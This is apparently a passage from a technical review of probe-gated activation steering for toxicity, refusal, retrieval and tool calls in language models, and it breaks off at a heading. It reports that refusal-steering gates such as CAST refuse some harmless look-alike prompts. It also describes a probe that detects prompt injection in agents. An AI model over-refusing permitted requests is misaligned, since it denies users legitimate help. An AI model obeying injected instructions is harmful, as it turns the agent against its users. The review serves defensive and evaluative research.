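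The probes need very little data. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted theirs on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, after averaging each sentence's activations and reducing the averages to five principal components. They used averages because nobody had labeled which tokens make a sentence toxic. At run time, however, the probe scores single tokens, a kind of input it was not trained on.

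The experiments tested the method on prompts designed to draw out toxic language. To limit side effects, they allowed accuracy on MMLU to fall by at most 3% and perplexity on Wikipedia sentences to rise by at most 5%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a rise suggests that steering has harmed the model's general language ability. The table gives the lowest toxicity each method reached within those limits. The LinEAS method learns its steering changes at all layers together.

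| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Mean-difference vector, ungated | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Mean-difference vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS, ungated | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

Across three steering methods and three models, adding DSAS removed between 18% and 65% of the toxicity that remained after ungated steering. The gain comes from stronger steering. At the same nominal strength, DSAS reduced toxicity slightly less than ungated steering, but it damaged ordinary text so little that the researchers could raise the strength well beyond the point where ungated steering exceeded the limits.

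Those limits favor gates in one respect. A good gate stays almost closed on Wikipedia sentences and exam questions, so neither measure shows what happens to the text when the gate is open. One sample output suggests that the text can stop making sense. In a demonstration that steered a model away from bananas, the gated model answered a prompt about a monkey's breakfast without mentioning bananas, but wrote about text files instead.

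### Steering against predicted error

Toxicity is a fairly uniform target, whereas a model can be wrong in many ways. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, trained linear probes to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct answer. Their method, MERA, makes the smallest change to the activation that brings the predicted error w·h down to a target α:

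h' = h + ((α − w·h)/‖w‖²)·w if w·h > α, and h' = h otherwise

‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w. Suppose it is 4, the predicted error is 0.7 and the target α is 0.4. The method adds −0.075w, which lowers the prediction by 0.075 × 4 = 0.3, to the target. The size of the change is proportional to how far the predicted error exceeds α, so it would be a third as large for a predicted error of 0.5, and there would be no change below 0.4.

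Lowering the probe's prediction doesn't necessarily correct the answer, so MERA includes a second check. Hedström and colleagues tried ten values of α on labeled questions and measured the change in accuracy for each. They accepted a value only if the gain exceeded a margin for chance:

√(ln(2K/δ)/(2N))

K is the number of values tried, N is the number of labeled questions, and δ is the accepted risk of a false conclusion. With K = 10 and δ = 0.01, the gain must exceed about 11 percentage points for 300 questions, or 3.6 points for 3,000. If no value passes, the method never steers on that task. This check measures the effect of intervening as well as the presence of an error, but only for a task as a whole.

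Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and five tasks, including spam detection, sentiment classification and two sets of MMLU questions. They read each model's answers in two ways, which gave 60 results. They scored each improvement as the fraction of the gap to perfect accuracy that steering closed. MERA improved accuracy in 24 cases, with scores of up to 0.87, made no difference in 34 and reduced it very slightly in two. The MMLU questions accounted for 24 of the 60 results but only three of the improvements.

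Abstaining can mean losing a large gain, which shows most clearly when the check is applied to a different steering direction. On the smallest Llama model, a vector taken from a logistic-regression probe and added at a fixed strength scored 0.88 for spam detection under one way of reading the answer. Under the other, it scored −1, meaning that accuracy fell to zero. With MERA's calibration, both scores were 0, so the check prevented the drop in accuracy but also removed the gain.

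Each of these tasks has a fixed set of answers, and Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that steering for one task might impair others. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues later included MERA in their toxicity tests, which took side effects into account. MERA left 13.2%, 4.6% and 15.3% of outputs toxic on the three models, about the same as an ungated mean-difference vector.

### Selecting the dimensions to change

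When CAST or DSAS steers, it changes every entry of the activation vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, argued that much of this change is wasted, because some entries have nothing to do with toxicity and others already have the value they would have in harmless text. Their method adds two filters to an existing gate:

h' = h + α·g(h)·(m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

Here g(h) is the score from CAST or DSAS, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Both filters are lists of zeros and ones, and an entry changes only if both have a 1 in that position.

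The filter m_sep stays fixed. Fereidouni and colleagues computed an AUROC for each entry, using its value alone as a probe, and kept the entry only if its AUROC was far enough from 0.5 to rule out chance. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC had to be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The filter m_post depends on the current token. It fits separate bell curves to an entry's values in undesired and desired text, and allows a change only if the current value is more likely under the undesired curve. If an entry averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with equal spread, the filter allows a change only when the value is above 1.

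The experiments used the same limits on side effects as the DSAS study, but measured MMLU by the probability of the correct option. On Gemma 3 4B, toxic outputs fell from 6.5% without steering to 3.5% with DSAS and 0.5% with DSAS and both filters. Adding the filters to CAST lowered the rate from 3.7% to 2.1%. The gains were smaller on Qwen 3 1.7B, where adding the filters lowered the rate from 4.1% to 2.3% with DSAS and from 3.6% to 2.1% with CAST. In a second task, removing mentions of concepts such as "cloud" or "church", about half of the original mentions remained on Gemma and 60% on Qwen with the filters, compared with about two thirds without them.

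Most of the improvement came from the filter that uses the current value, which beat the fixed filter in seven of eight comparisons. Each reported figure is the lowest rate across a range of steering strengths, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, though the large drop on Gemma is harder to explain that way.

### Hard switches and graded ones

A graded gate should help when harm grows faster than benefit as steering gets stronger. Let p be the probability that steering is needed, B the benefit of full-strength steering when it is needed, and C the harm when it isn't. If the gate applies a share a of full strength, and benefit and harm both grow in proportion to a, the expected effect is a(pB − (1−p)C), so a hard switch at p = C/(B+C) is ideal. If harm instead grows with the square of a, the best value of a is pB/(2(1−p)C), capped at 1, which rises smoothly with the probe's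 score. Steering is probably closer to the second case, since strong vectors can make text incoherent.

However, the measured difference is small. Fereidouni and colleagues ran CAST and DSAS with the same kind of steering vector, at the same layer and under the same limits. Without the extra filters, DSAS's graded gate did better in two of four comparisons and CAST's hard gate did better in the other two, mostly by narrow margins. The earlier DSAS study found a much larger gap on a Gemma model, where CAST left 14.1% of outputs toxic and DSAS left 3.5%. The two studies used different models and prompts, but it may also matter that DSAS's designers ran the earlier one.

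Canesse and colleagues' tests included AdaSteer, a graded method that sets the strength of two vectors according to where the activation lies along a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction. On average across the four smaller models, it refused 85% of the harmful prompts and 17% of the matched harmless ones, compared with 73% and 20% for CAST. But it lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 11.9 points, more than CAST did on three of the four models. AdaSteer's steering strength never quite reaches zero, so it affects answers to unrelated questions, which CAST leaves unchanged when its gate is off.

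Hard and graded gates also fail differently. If a DSAS probe learns nothing, its scores stay near 0.5, so every input is steered at about half strength. A hard switch with an uninformative probe would apply the full vector to an arbitrary set of inputs. Grading does not protect against a probe that is confidently wrong, which is a particular risk on unfamiliar inputs. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) addresses that risk by adding a factor that weakens steering as a prompt becomes less like the training examples and eventually turns it off.

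*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) avoids setting the steering strength by hand. It trains a gate at every layer to choose the strength at which the model best predicts example texts with the desired attribute. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) kept the strength fixed and limited the share of tokens that a gate could steer. One of their gates picks the tokens currently furthest from the desired behavior. Another also keeps a running average of recent shortfalls, so it steers more often during a long drift than after a single stray word. On two models and three target behaviors, these gates changed behavior more than the other gates under the same limit, including one that chose tokens at random. The gate with the running average had its largest advantage when the limit was low.

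### The case for doing without a probe

A probe needs labeled data, a choice of layer and a threshold, and each can go wrong. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, proposed to skip the probe and learn a correction that adapts to the activation directly. Their method, FLORAIN, edits the activation a at a single layer:

f(a) = (I + L(a)Rᵀ)a + s

The term I leaves the activation a unchanged, s is a fixed shift, and the product L(a)Rᵀ adds a correction that varies with a. R is a fixed matrix with few columns, and L(a) is a matrix of the same shape computed from a. To train the correction, Jiang and colleagues drew an ellipsoid around the activations of true answers to each question and moved it slightly away from those of false answers. Training penalizes an edited activation only for its distance outside the ellipsoid. An activation already inside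 incurs no penalty and so is not pushed to change further, which makes the method somewhat selective, like a gate, without a yes-or-no decision.

FLORAIN scored higher than *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), or ITI, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. ITI trains a probe for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and steers the heads whose probes best separate truth from falsehood. On Llama 7B, the share of answers that were both true and informative, estimated by multiplying the two rates, rose from 21.2% to 26.5% with ITI and 31.5% with FLORAIN. It rose from 32.9% to 35.9% with ITI and 36.8% with FLORAIN on Llama 3 8B, and from 51.9% to 57.0% with ITI and 60.7% with FLORAIN on Llama 2 Chat 13B. FLORAIN shifted the models' predictions slightly more than ITI did.

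This result doesn't count against probe gates, because ITI uses probes to decide where to steer and then steers on every input. The comparison shows that a learned correction can beat a set of probe-selected shifts, but it doesn't include CAST, DSAS or MERA. TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to lead models into error, so it contains few of the easy cases that a gate should leave unsteered. A much simpler method, putting 50 example questions and answers in the prompt, scored 36.1% on Llama 7B, higher than either steering method. Combining the examples with FLORAIN raised the score to 45.3%.

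AlphaSteer challenges probe gates more directly, since it uses no probe or threshold. It learns a matrix that turns the current activation into a refusal vector, constrained so that activations from harmless training prompts produce almost no change. In Canesse and colleagues' tests, it refused more harmful prompts and fewer matched harmless ones than CAST on all four smaller models. On Qwen 2.5 3B, it refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and 5.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 82.5% and 17.6% for CAST. But it did worse on unrelated questions, lowering MMLU scores by about 10 points on Mistral and Gemma, where CAST lowered them by around 1 point or less. This may be because exam questions differ from the harmless prompts used to fit the matrix. In the DSAS study's toxicity tests, AlphaSteer did much better than CAST on Gemma, much worse on the larger Qwen model and about the same on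 the smaller one.

### How far the benchmark results reach

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The largest model tested, Llama 4 Scout, was the one on which CAST's gate brought no benefit. Larger models may gain less from a gate if they tolerate a refusal vector better, but one result isn't enough to establish this.

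The researchers also tuned their gates on data much like the test data. Even Canesse and colleagues chose their thresholds using prompts from the same four families as the test prompts, including harmless look-alikes. CAST still refused 20% of the look-alikes on average, and it could well refuse a larger share of look-alikes of a new kind. Canesse and colleagues also compared only steering methods, so it is unknown whether, with the same gate, blocking the answer would work better than steering the model into refusing.

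Canesse and colleagues compared only methods developed by others, which is rare in this literature. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, compared five defenses, including CAST and probe-gated steering, but withdrew the empirical results in November 2026 after finding errors in the evaluation code.

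## Benchmark experiments on gated retrieval and tool use

Fetching documents takes time, and the wrong documents can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right. *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) compared never retrieving with fetching five Wikipedia passages for every question, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Retrieval added 2.9 to 3.8 seconds per question and lowered accuracy on three question sets by 1.4 to 5.4 percentage points.

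Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that retrieval improved answers on average on all three of their question sets, but made more than 30% of answers worse on one of them, HotpotQA. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search generally makes models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

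As Biau and Boyer's analysis implied, a retrieval gate has to predict both that the model lacks the answer and that the documents would supply it. Wang and colleagues give a condition under which a threshold on the model's uncertainty can predict both. Let Δ be 1 if retrieval corrects the model's answer to a question, −1 if it makes a correct answer wrong, and 0 if it does neither. If the average Δ is zero or negative below some uncertainty threshold and zero or positive above it, retrieving only above that threshold is at least as accurate as always or never retrieving. The condition can fail if the model is least certain about facts that the documents don't contain.

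### Reading the activations of a first answer

*Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early gate of this kind for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model first answers without documents, writing a short rationale and then the answer. At every second layer from the sixth onwards, the gate averages the activations over all of these tokens, normalizes the average and passes it to a separate small neural network with one hidden layer. Each network gives one score for retrieving and one for not retrieving. The gate adds up each score across layers and compares the difference between the totals with a threshold. If the gate triggers retrieval, the model answers again with documents, and the gate checks the new answer in the same way.

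Baek and colleagues trained the networks on 26,060 answers, half right and half wrong, labeling wrong answers "retrieve" and right ones "don't retrieve". They had the model answer each question both with and without documents, but labeled each answer separately. The networks therefore learned to detect errors, and the labels didn't show whether documents would correct them. Most of the networks classified about 70% of test answers correctly.

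The table gives averages over five question sets. Exact match requires the answer to be the same as the reference, while accuracy also accepts longer answers that contain it. FLARE and DRAGIN are earlier methods that retrieve when the model gives its tokens low probabilities, and Adaptive-RAG applies a separate classifier to the question.

| Method | Gemma 2B, accuracy | Gemma 2B, exact match | Mistral 7B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, exact match |
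|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never retrieve | 29.2% | 19.0% | 24.4% | 17.6% |
| Retrieve once | 27.4% | 14.0% | 32.4% | 19.4% |
| FLARE | 21.3% | 11.8% | 29.9% | 18.8% |
| DRAGIN | 25.1% | 22.4% | 28.1% | 21.2% |
| Adaptive-RAG | 26.8% | 14.0% | 30.2% | 20.7% |
| Probing-RAG | 35.8% | 22.8% | 34.7% | 23.0% |

With Gemma, Probing-RAG skipped retrieval on 57% of questions but retrieved several times on another 22%, so its 1,988 searches for 2,500 questions were only 20% fewer than one search per question. The gate did preserve more of the answers that Gemma got right without retrieval. Retrieving once for every question lost 15% to 30% of those answers, depending on the question set, while Probing-RAG lost 3% to 9%.

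Some of the improvement probably comes from how Probing-RAG searches rather than from the gate. Probing-RAG puts the model's first rationale and answer into the search query and can search again, whereas the retrieve-once baseline searches before the model has written anything. The size of Probing-RAG's lead also depends on the measure. On Gemma, it leads DRAGIN by 10.7 points in accuracy but by 0.4 in exact match.

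Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a different method to build a similar gate in *CtrlA*. They extracted one direction for honesty and one for confidence from the model's activations, then steered along the honesty direction and monitored the confidence direction to decide when to retrieve. CtrlA did better than earlier adaptive retrieval methods on a range of tasks, but because it also steers the model, that result doesn't show how much the confidence reading contributed.

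### Predicting what the documents will add

Dado and colleagues trained their predictor directly on the effect of retrieval. Their Internal Prober runs the model on the question alone and on the question with five retrieved passages. Before the model writes an answer, the prober predicts the answer's quality from the final activation of each run. The estimated gain from retrieval is the logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions. The correlation between estimated and actual gain was 0.35 to 0.61 across two models, two search methods, three question sets and three measures of answer quality. For predictors that used only the question's words and their frequency in the document collection, the correlation was at most 0.14.

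This accuracy requires documents that have already been retrieved, so the gate can keep bad passages out of the answer but can't save a search. Unlike a usual probe, the Internal Prober also trains small add-on weights, known as LoRA adapters, that change the model's activations for the task. Each version needed 24,000 training questions.

### Gates that read only output probabilities

Wang and colleagues' gate, TARG, needs no training. The model drafts 20 tokens without documents, and the gate measures how close the runner-up came to the chosen token at each step:

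U = (1/k) Σ exp(−g_t/β)

Here k is the number of drafted tokens, g_t is the gap between the raw scores of the two most likely tokens at step t, and β is 3. A tie adds 1 to the sum, a gap of 3 adds 0.37 and a gap of 9 adds 0.05. The gate retrieves if U is above a threshold. Another version uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

The table shows exact match for the Qwen model, with the share of questions on which each gate retrieved in brackets.

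| Policy | TriviaQA | PopQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never retrieve | 60.8% | 20.0% | 38.8% |
| Always retrieve | 57.6% | 14.6% | 37.4% |
| TARG, gap between tokens | 62.2% (34%) | 23.0% (12%) | 39.6% (30%) |
| TARG, entropy | 61.8% (3%) | 22.4% (12%) | 39.6% (5%) |

Wang and colleagues recommend the gap because entropy varies little between questions in models trained to follow instructions. But at these thresholds, entropy did almost as well with far fewer retrievals on two of the three question sets. The smaller differences in score deserve little weight. A third version, based on disagreement among five short drafts, scored 1 point higher on TriviaQA than never retrieving, but it retrieved on only 0.6% of questions, so documents can account for at most 0.6 points of that gain.

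When TARG's gate could also trigger retrieval later in the answer, at the same threshold, it retrieved much more often but accuracy barely improved. This would be expected when false alarms add up over repeated checks.

L-RAG (Voloshyn, 2026) first gives the model a short summary of a document, then retrieves detailed passages only if the average entropy of the model's opening tokens exceeds a threshold. On 500 reading-comprehension questions, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was 77.8% accurate when it always retrieved. A threshold of 0.5 gave 78.2% accuracy with 8% fewer retrievals, and a threshold of 1.0 gave 76.0% with 26% fewer. The reductions are modest because average entropy was above both thresholds for correct answers (1.72) as well as errors (2.20), so L-RAG still retrieves passages for most questions.

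### Which signal predicts better

The most direct comparison comes from Dado and colleagues, who also tested a predictor based on how much the documents reduce the highest entropy in the answer. The Internal Prober's estimates correlated better with the actual gain in 34 of 36 comparisons, even though the entropy method requires generating answers with and without the documents first. However, the Internal Prober had the advantage of training on thousands of labeled questions, while the entropy method used none. A text classifier that read the question, the passages and both finished answers outperformed both methods in every comparison, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.89.

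Comparisons of complete systems are less favorable to specialized gates. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 general methods for estimating uncertainty with eight designed for adaptive retrieval and found that the general methods produced answers of similar quality with less computation. It also found that how well a method recognizes what the model knows does not reliably predict the quality of the final answers.

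TARG's main experiments compare it only with always and never retrieving, so they don't show whether a probe would do better. For a designer with labeled questions, activations look like the stronger signal for deciding when to retrieve, though not necessarily for detecting false answers in general. The designer doesn't need many labels. Baek and colleagues found that Probing-RAG's accuracy on Gemma fell only from 35.8% to 34.5% when they trained it on 1,000 examples. Without labels, output probabilities are the obvious place to start.

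### Stronger models and confident errors

A gate prevents less harm if newer models already ignore irrelevant passages. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined this by using a language model to filter out unhelpful retrieved passages. The older Alpaca 7B scored an average of 17.8 across three tasks with ten ranked passages and 20.2 after filtering. Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode scored 34.4 with all ten and 32.8 after filtering. Feng and colleagues conclude that adaptive retrieval improves answers for weak models and mainly saves computation for strong ones.

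Their own figures suggest that strong models could still gain from better-chosen passages. GPT-4o scored 34.5 with no passages, dropped to 26.8 with one and reached 35.3 with ten. Choosing the best number of passages for each question in hindsight would have raised the score to 49.1. Part of that gain is luck, because the best of eleven attempts will score above the average one even if the attempts differ only by chance.

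A gate that relies on confidence can also fail after the first search. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a question about which pharaoh an Egyptian temple honors. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search returned material about Ramesses II, and the model answered "Ramesses II" five times out of five. A gate that searches again only when sampled answers disagree would not search again here. In Julka's tests, all five samples agreed for 42% of wrong answers when the system searched a knowledge graph, and for 59% when it searched ordinary text. Not all of these errors come from bad retrieval, since a model can also be consistently wrong by itself.

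Julka's remedy was to accept an answer only if the sampled answers agreed, the passages supported it and the search looked sound. This raised precision from 69.7% to 91.9%, but only 7.7% of answers passed. These tests used no activation probes, so they don't show whether a probe would detect that a confident answer is based on the wrong documents.

### Reading a tool decision before the reasoning

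Agents also make unnecessary calls to tools other than search. *ToolGate* (2026) compared the answers that an image-and-text agent favored just before and just after each tool call. Most calls left the answer unchanged, and the rest corrected a wrong answer about as often as they made a correct one wrong. The study's gate cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per task, mostly by removing those that didn't change the answer.

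Probes can often predict very early whether a model will call a tool. *Therefore I am. I Think* tested this with two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B, on two sets of tool-use tasks. Before the models had written any reasoning, probes predicted tool calls with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and task set, and above 0.95 in three. Their predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

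Steering along the same direction at the strongest setting reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and task, while a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. Some of the reversals made no sense. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the unsteered model replied that it couldn't play music, but the steered model set the volume to 100.

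A probe at an early layer may detect the kind of request before the model has decided whether to call a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that a probe at the first layer of Qwen3 8B could distinguish requests for action from requests for analysis with an AUROC above 0.9. The model's preference for the token that opens a tool call became clear only at layer 27. The decision also depended on the available tools. Requests for a review led to a call 4% of the time when the tool was for writing and 100% when it was for submitting reviews. A probe that had learned only the kind of request would fail to predict the decision when the tools changed.

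*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) treats whether a model needs a tool and whether it will call one as separate targets for probes, because a model's activations can indicate a need that the model doesn't act on. A gate that only predicted the model's own choice would not improve on that choice.

### Gates on tool calls

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool for a task. They ran six models without tools on arithmetic, factual questions and step-by-step procedures, and labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. A probe on the last prompt token, using all layers, predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96 within each level of difficulty, so the probe did more than separate easy tasks from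 hard ones.

Their gate writes the first sentence of the model's reply, saying either that the model needs a tool or that it can solve the task directly. Averaged over the six models, this saved 0.48 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling the models that tools were expensive saved about as many calls, 0.46 per task, but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The Llama models often ignored the opening sentence, and the gate fully controlled them only when it also forced the format of the reply. The benchmark suits this kind of gate because its tools are designed to supply what the model lacks, so failure without a tool is a good predictor that the tool will help. It is a weaker predictor when the tool is a search engine.

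Small models can have the opposite problem and call tools too rarely. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen 2.5 1.5B that recognized tasks needing a tool with an AUROC above 0.999, although the model called a tool on only 11.5% of them. ASA uses the same steering formula as CAST but changes only the activation of the last prompt token, once, before the model starts to write. Its gate g has three settings instead of two. It is 1 if the probe's score is above a threshold τ, which promotes a call, −1 if the score is below 1 − τ, which suppresses one, and 0 otherwise. A small classifier chooses the probe for the type of task (code, math, search or translation), and the steering vector combines a vector for that type with a general one. The table compares ASA with variants and with LoRA fine-tuning.

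| Set-up | Called a tool when needed | Called a tool when not needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No steering | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| ASA | 35.4% | 5.2% |
| ASA, told the correct task type | 35.4% | 1.0% |
| Same steering without the gate | 36.5% | 50.0% |
| Random vector of the same length | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| LoRA fine-tuning (rank 16) | 58.3% | 45.8% |

The gate cut the rate of false triggers by 45 points and the rate of correct ones by only about one point, a much better tradeoff than CAST's gate achieved on harmless look-alike prompts. But even with a nearly perfect probe, ASA missed 65% of the calls it should have produced. The weak part here is the steering, which often fails to turn a correct detection into a call. The steering also lowered the accuracy of tool names from 96% to 74%.

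On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ASA raised correct calls from 43.8% to 71.9% and lowered false triggers from 8.4% to 7.0%. Those figures use the best steering strength for each type of task, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

Other gates stop an action that the model is about to take. *AASE* (2026), from Google, describes probes for harmful content, breaches of company policy and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The prompt-injection probe, called Agent Action Gating, had an AUROC of at least 0.88 on all seven models tested with InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks. The framework took 33 milliseconds per check and detected 88% of positive cases, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, took 306 milliseconds and detected 50%. A gate that checks every action needs to be fast, but it also needs a low false-alarm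 rate, particularly where attacks are rare.

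## Trials in which a probe triggers a warning or a recheck

A gate can also change the text the model sees instead of its activations, for instance by telling it that its last claim looks wrong. The model can then keep a correct claim after a false alarm, which steering doesn't allow. But a warning helps only if the model can do better when it rechecks its claim, and results differ across trials on how often it can.

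### Rechecking claims in long answers

The largest reported gain comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and tested it on 999 requests for long, detailed answers about people, medicine, law and academic citations. Without the monitor, answers averaged about 64 checkable claims, such as names, dates and numbers, of which 17.5 were hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

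The monitor uses two probes. A localization probe marks where each claim begins and ends by predicting, for every token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it. A classification probe reads the activations across the whole claim, at layers 20 and 30 of 48, and estimates the probability that the claim is false. Both are more complex than a linear probe, and the localization probe is a small four-layer transformer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, produced the training labels by extracting about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and checking them with web searches.

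If a claim scores 0.7 or more, the system opens a separate context and asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. The prompt presents the answer as a student's work in which a grader has flagged one statement. Gemma chooses an action and writes a short continuation, often beginning "actually, let me check that". The system leaves the original claim in the text and inserts any retraction or correction directly after it, and Gemma continues the answer from there. The system can do this up to 30 times per answer.

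On validation data, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94. In use, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. Prasad and colleagues measured both at a single threshold, which they did not tune for the evaluation. The probe also had a harder task in use, because it relied on the localization probe for the boundaries of each claim, which Gemini had supplied during validation. The version of Gemma it read had received further training, but this seems to have mattered little, since recall when the system inserted no corrections was 62% on the original model and 61% on the trained one. The monitor raised about 0.9 false alarms per answer, flagging 2% of the claims that were not hallucinations.

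The trained model with the monitor left 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model without it. Training contributed 10 of those 58 percentage points. It used other probes as a reward and made the model hallucinate less even without corrections. Another 35 points came from how inserted corrections affected the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves, after subtracting the harm from false alarms. This version of the system also drafted each correction 32 times and used a probe to help choose among the drafts.

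The original model, using the same monitor and writing each correction only once, left 31% fewer hallucinations. The table gives averages per answer over three runs.

| | Original model, no monitor | Original model with monitor | Trained model with monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checkable claims | 63.6 | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| Hallucinations written | 17.5 | 13.0 | 9.6 |
| Hallucinations caught | – | 8.0 | 5.4 |
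| Properly corrected or retracted | – | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Harmful false alarms | – | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Hallucinations left | 17.5 | 12.0 | 7.4 |

The original model properly dealt with only 21% of the errors that the monitor caught, yet it wrote 4.5 fewer hallucinations per answer, so most of the benefit came from later claims. Prasad and colleagues suggest that corrections earlier in the text lead the model to write more cautiously. The model also made slightly fewer claims, but this doesn't fully explain the drop in hallucinations, because the share of claims that were false also fell, from 28% to 21%.

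This makes it hard to tell how much the probe contributes. If a few retractions make the rest of an answer more careful, then inserting retractions after randomly chosen claims, or giving a stern instruction at the start, might have some of the same effect. None of the reported configurations tested either possibility.

Even the trained model mishandled 42% of the errors the monitor caught. It fixed 22% and properly retracted 36%. The monitor caught only 56% of hallucinations, so about a third of all hallucinations in the finished answers were followed by a proper correction or retraction.

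Fixing a false claim is much harder than withdrawing it. To collect training data for the reward probes, Prasad and colleagues showed the original model 1.14 million of its own false claims. It tried to correct 48% of them, defended 40% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the attempted corrections succeeded, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right detail. Corrections usually failed because the model didn't address the actual error.

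Training made false alarms more harmful. The original model kept its claim in about 38% of false alarms, but the trained model almost never did. Suppose casting doubt on a true claim does as much harm as repairing a false one does good. With a success rate of 58%, the formula C/(sB+C) then gives a break-even precision of 63%, counting only the direct effects of the corrections. The monitor's precision of 85% is well above that, but a probe that lost precision on unfamiliar topics might fall below it.

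In about 3% of answers, an inserted correction derailed the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model corrected a detail, then wrongly retracted its claim to know of any such case. After that, it alternated between discussing the case and denying knowledge of it. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, but those answers contained no insertions, so the comparison doesn't show whether insertions make an answer worse to read.

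Gemini also supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades, so a probe that had learned one of Gemini's errors could be graded as successful for repeating it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against such errors.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

The results are much weaker in arithmetic. Goel and colleagues, whose probes detected planted errors almost perfectly, also used them to trigger rechecks. In problems with two to four steps, they replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number that was off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit, and had the model continue.

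The probes detected corruption in general, not just the types of error in their training data. When Goel and colleagues left one type out of training, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91. But they could not predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

Goel and colleagues tried three responses when a probe fired. The first added a fixed instruction to recheck the work. The second deleted the previous step and had the model write it again. The third, branch-and-pick, generated four versions of the next step and kept one. In the table, "rescued" means an answer changed from wrong to right, and "broken" means it changed from right to wrong. The Qwen results cover 65 problems.

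| Response | Model | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction to recheck | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0 | 0 |
| Rewriting the previous step | Qwen 2.5 3B | 21 | 16 |
| Branch-and-pick | Qwen 2.5 3B | 4 | 1 |
| Branch-and-pick | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0 |

The paper's abstract groups the recheck instruction with rewriting as responses that break about as many answers as they rescue, but in the itemized results for Qwen, the recheck instruction changed nothing. Branch-and-pick looks safest, but it used about ten times as much computation and changed only four answers. If rescues and breaks were equally likely, four changes would be all rescues or all breaks one time in eight.

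The effect of rewriting depended on the kind of error. When the planted error was a wrong unit, rewriting corrected seven wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. When the error confused a percentage with its remainder, such as 80% with 20%, rewriting corrected two answers and made four wrong. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the response according to the type of error. That would require another classifier, and each type had only 9 to 16 examples.

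These experiments provide little evidence about the value of the gate, because all 65 problems contained a planted error. The probe fired on 96% to 100% of problems with such errors, so the gated system behaved almost exactly like one that always intervenes.

There was also little accuracy to recover. Except in one model's reasoning mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error. Planted errors lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, which is roughly what a perfect repair could be expected to recover. On Qwen, rewriting produced a net gain of five correct answers out of 65, or about 8 points. This is near that limit but could easily be due to chance.

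### Predicting the wrong answer itself

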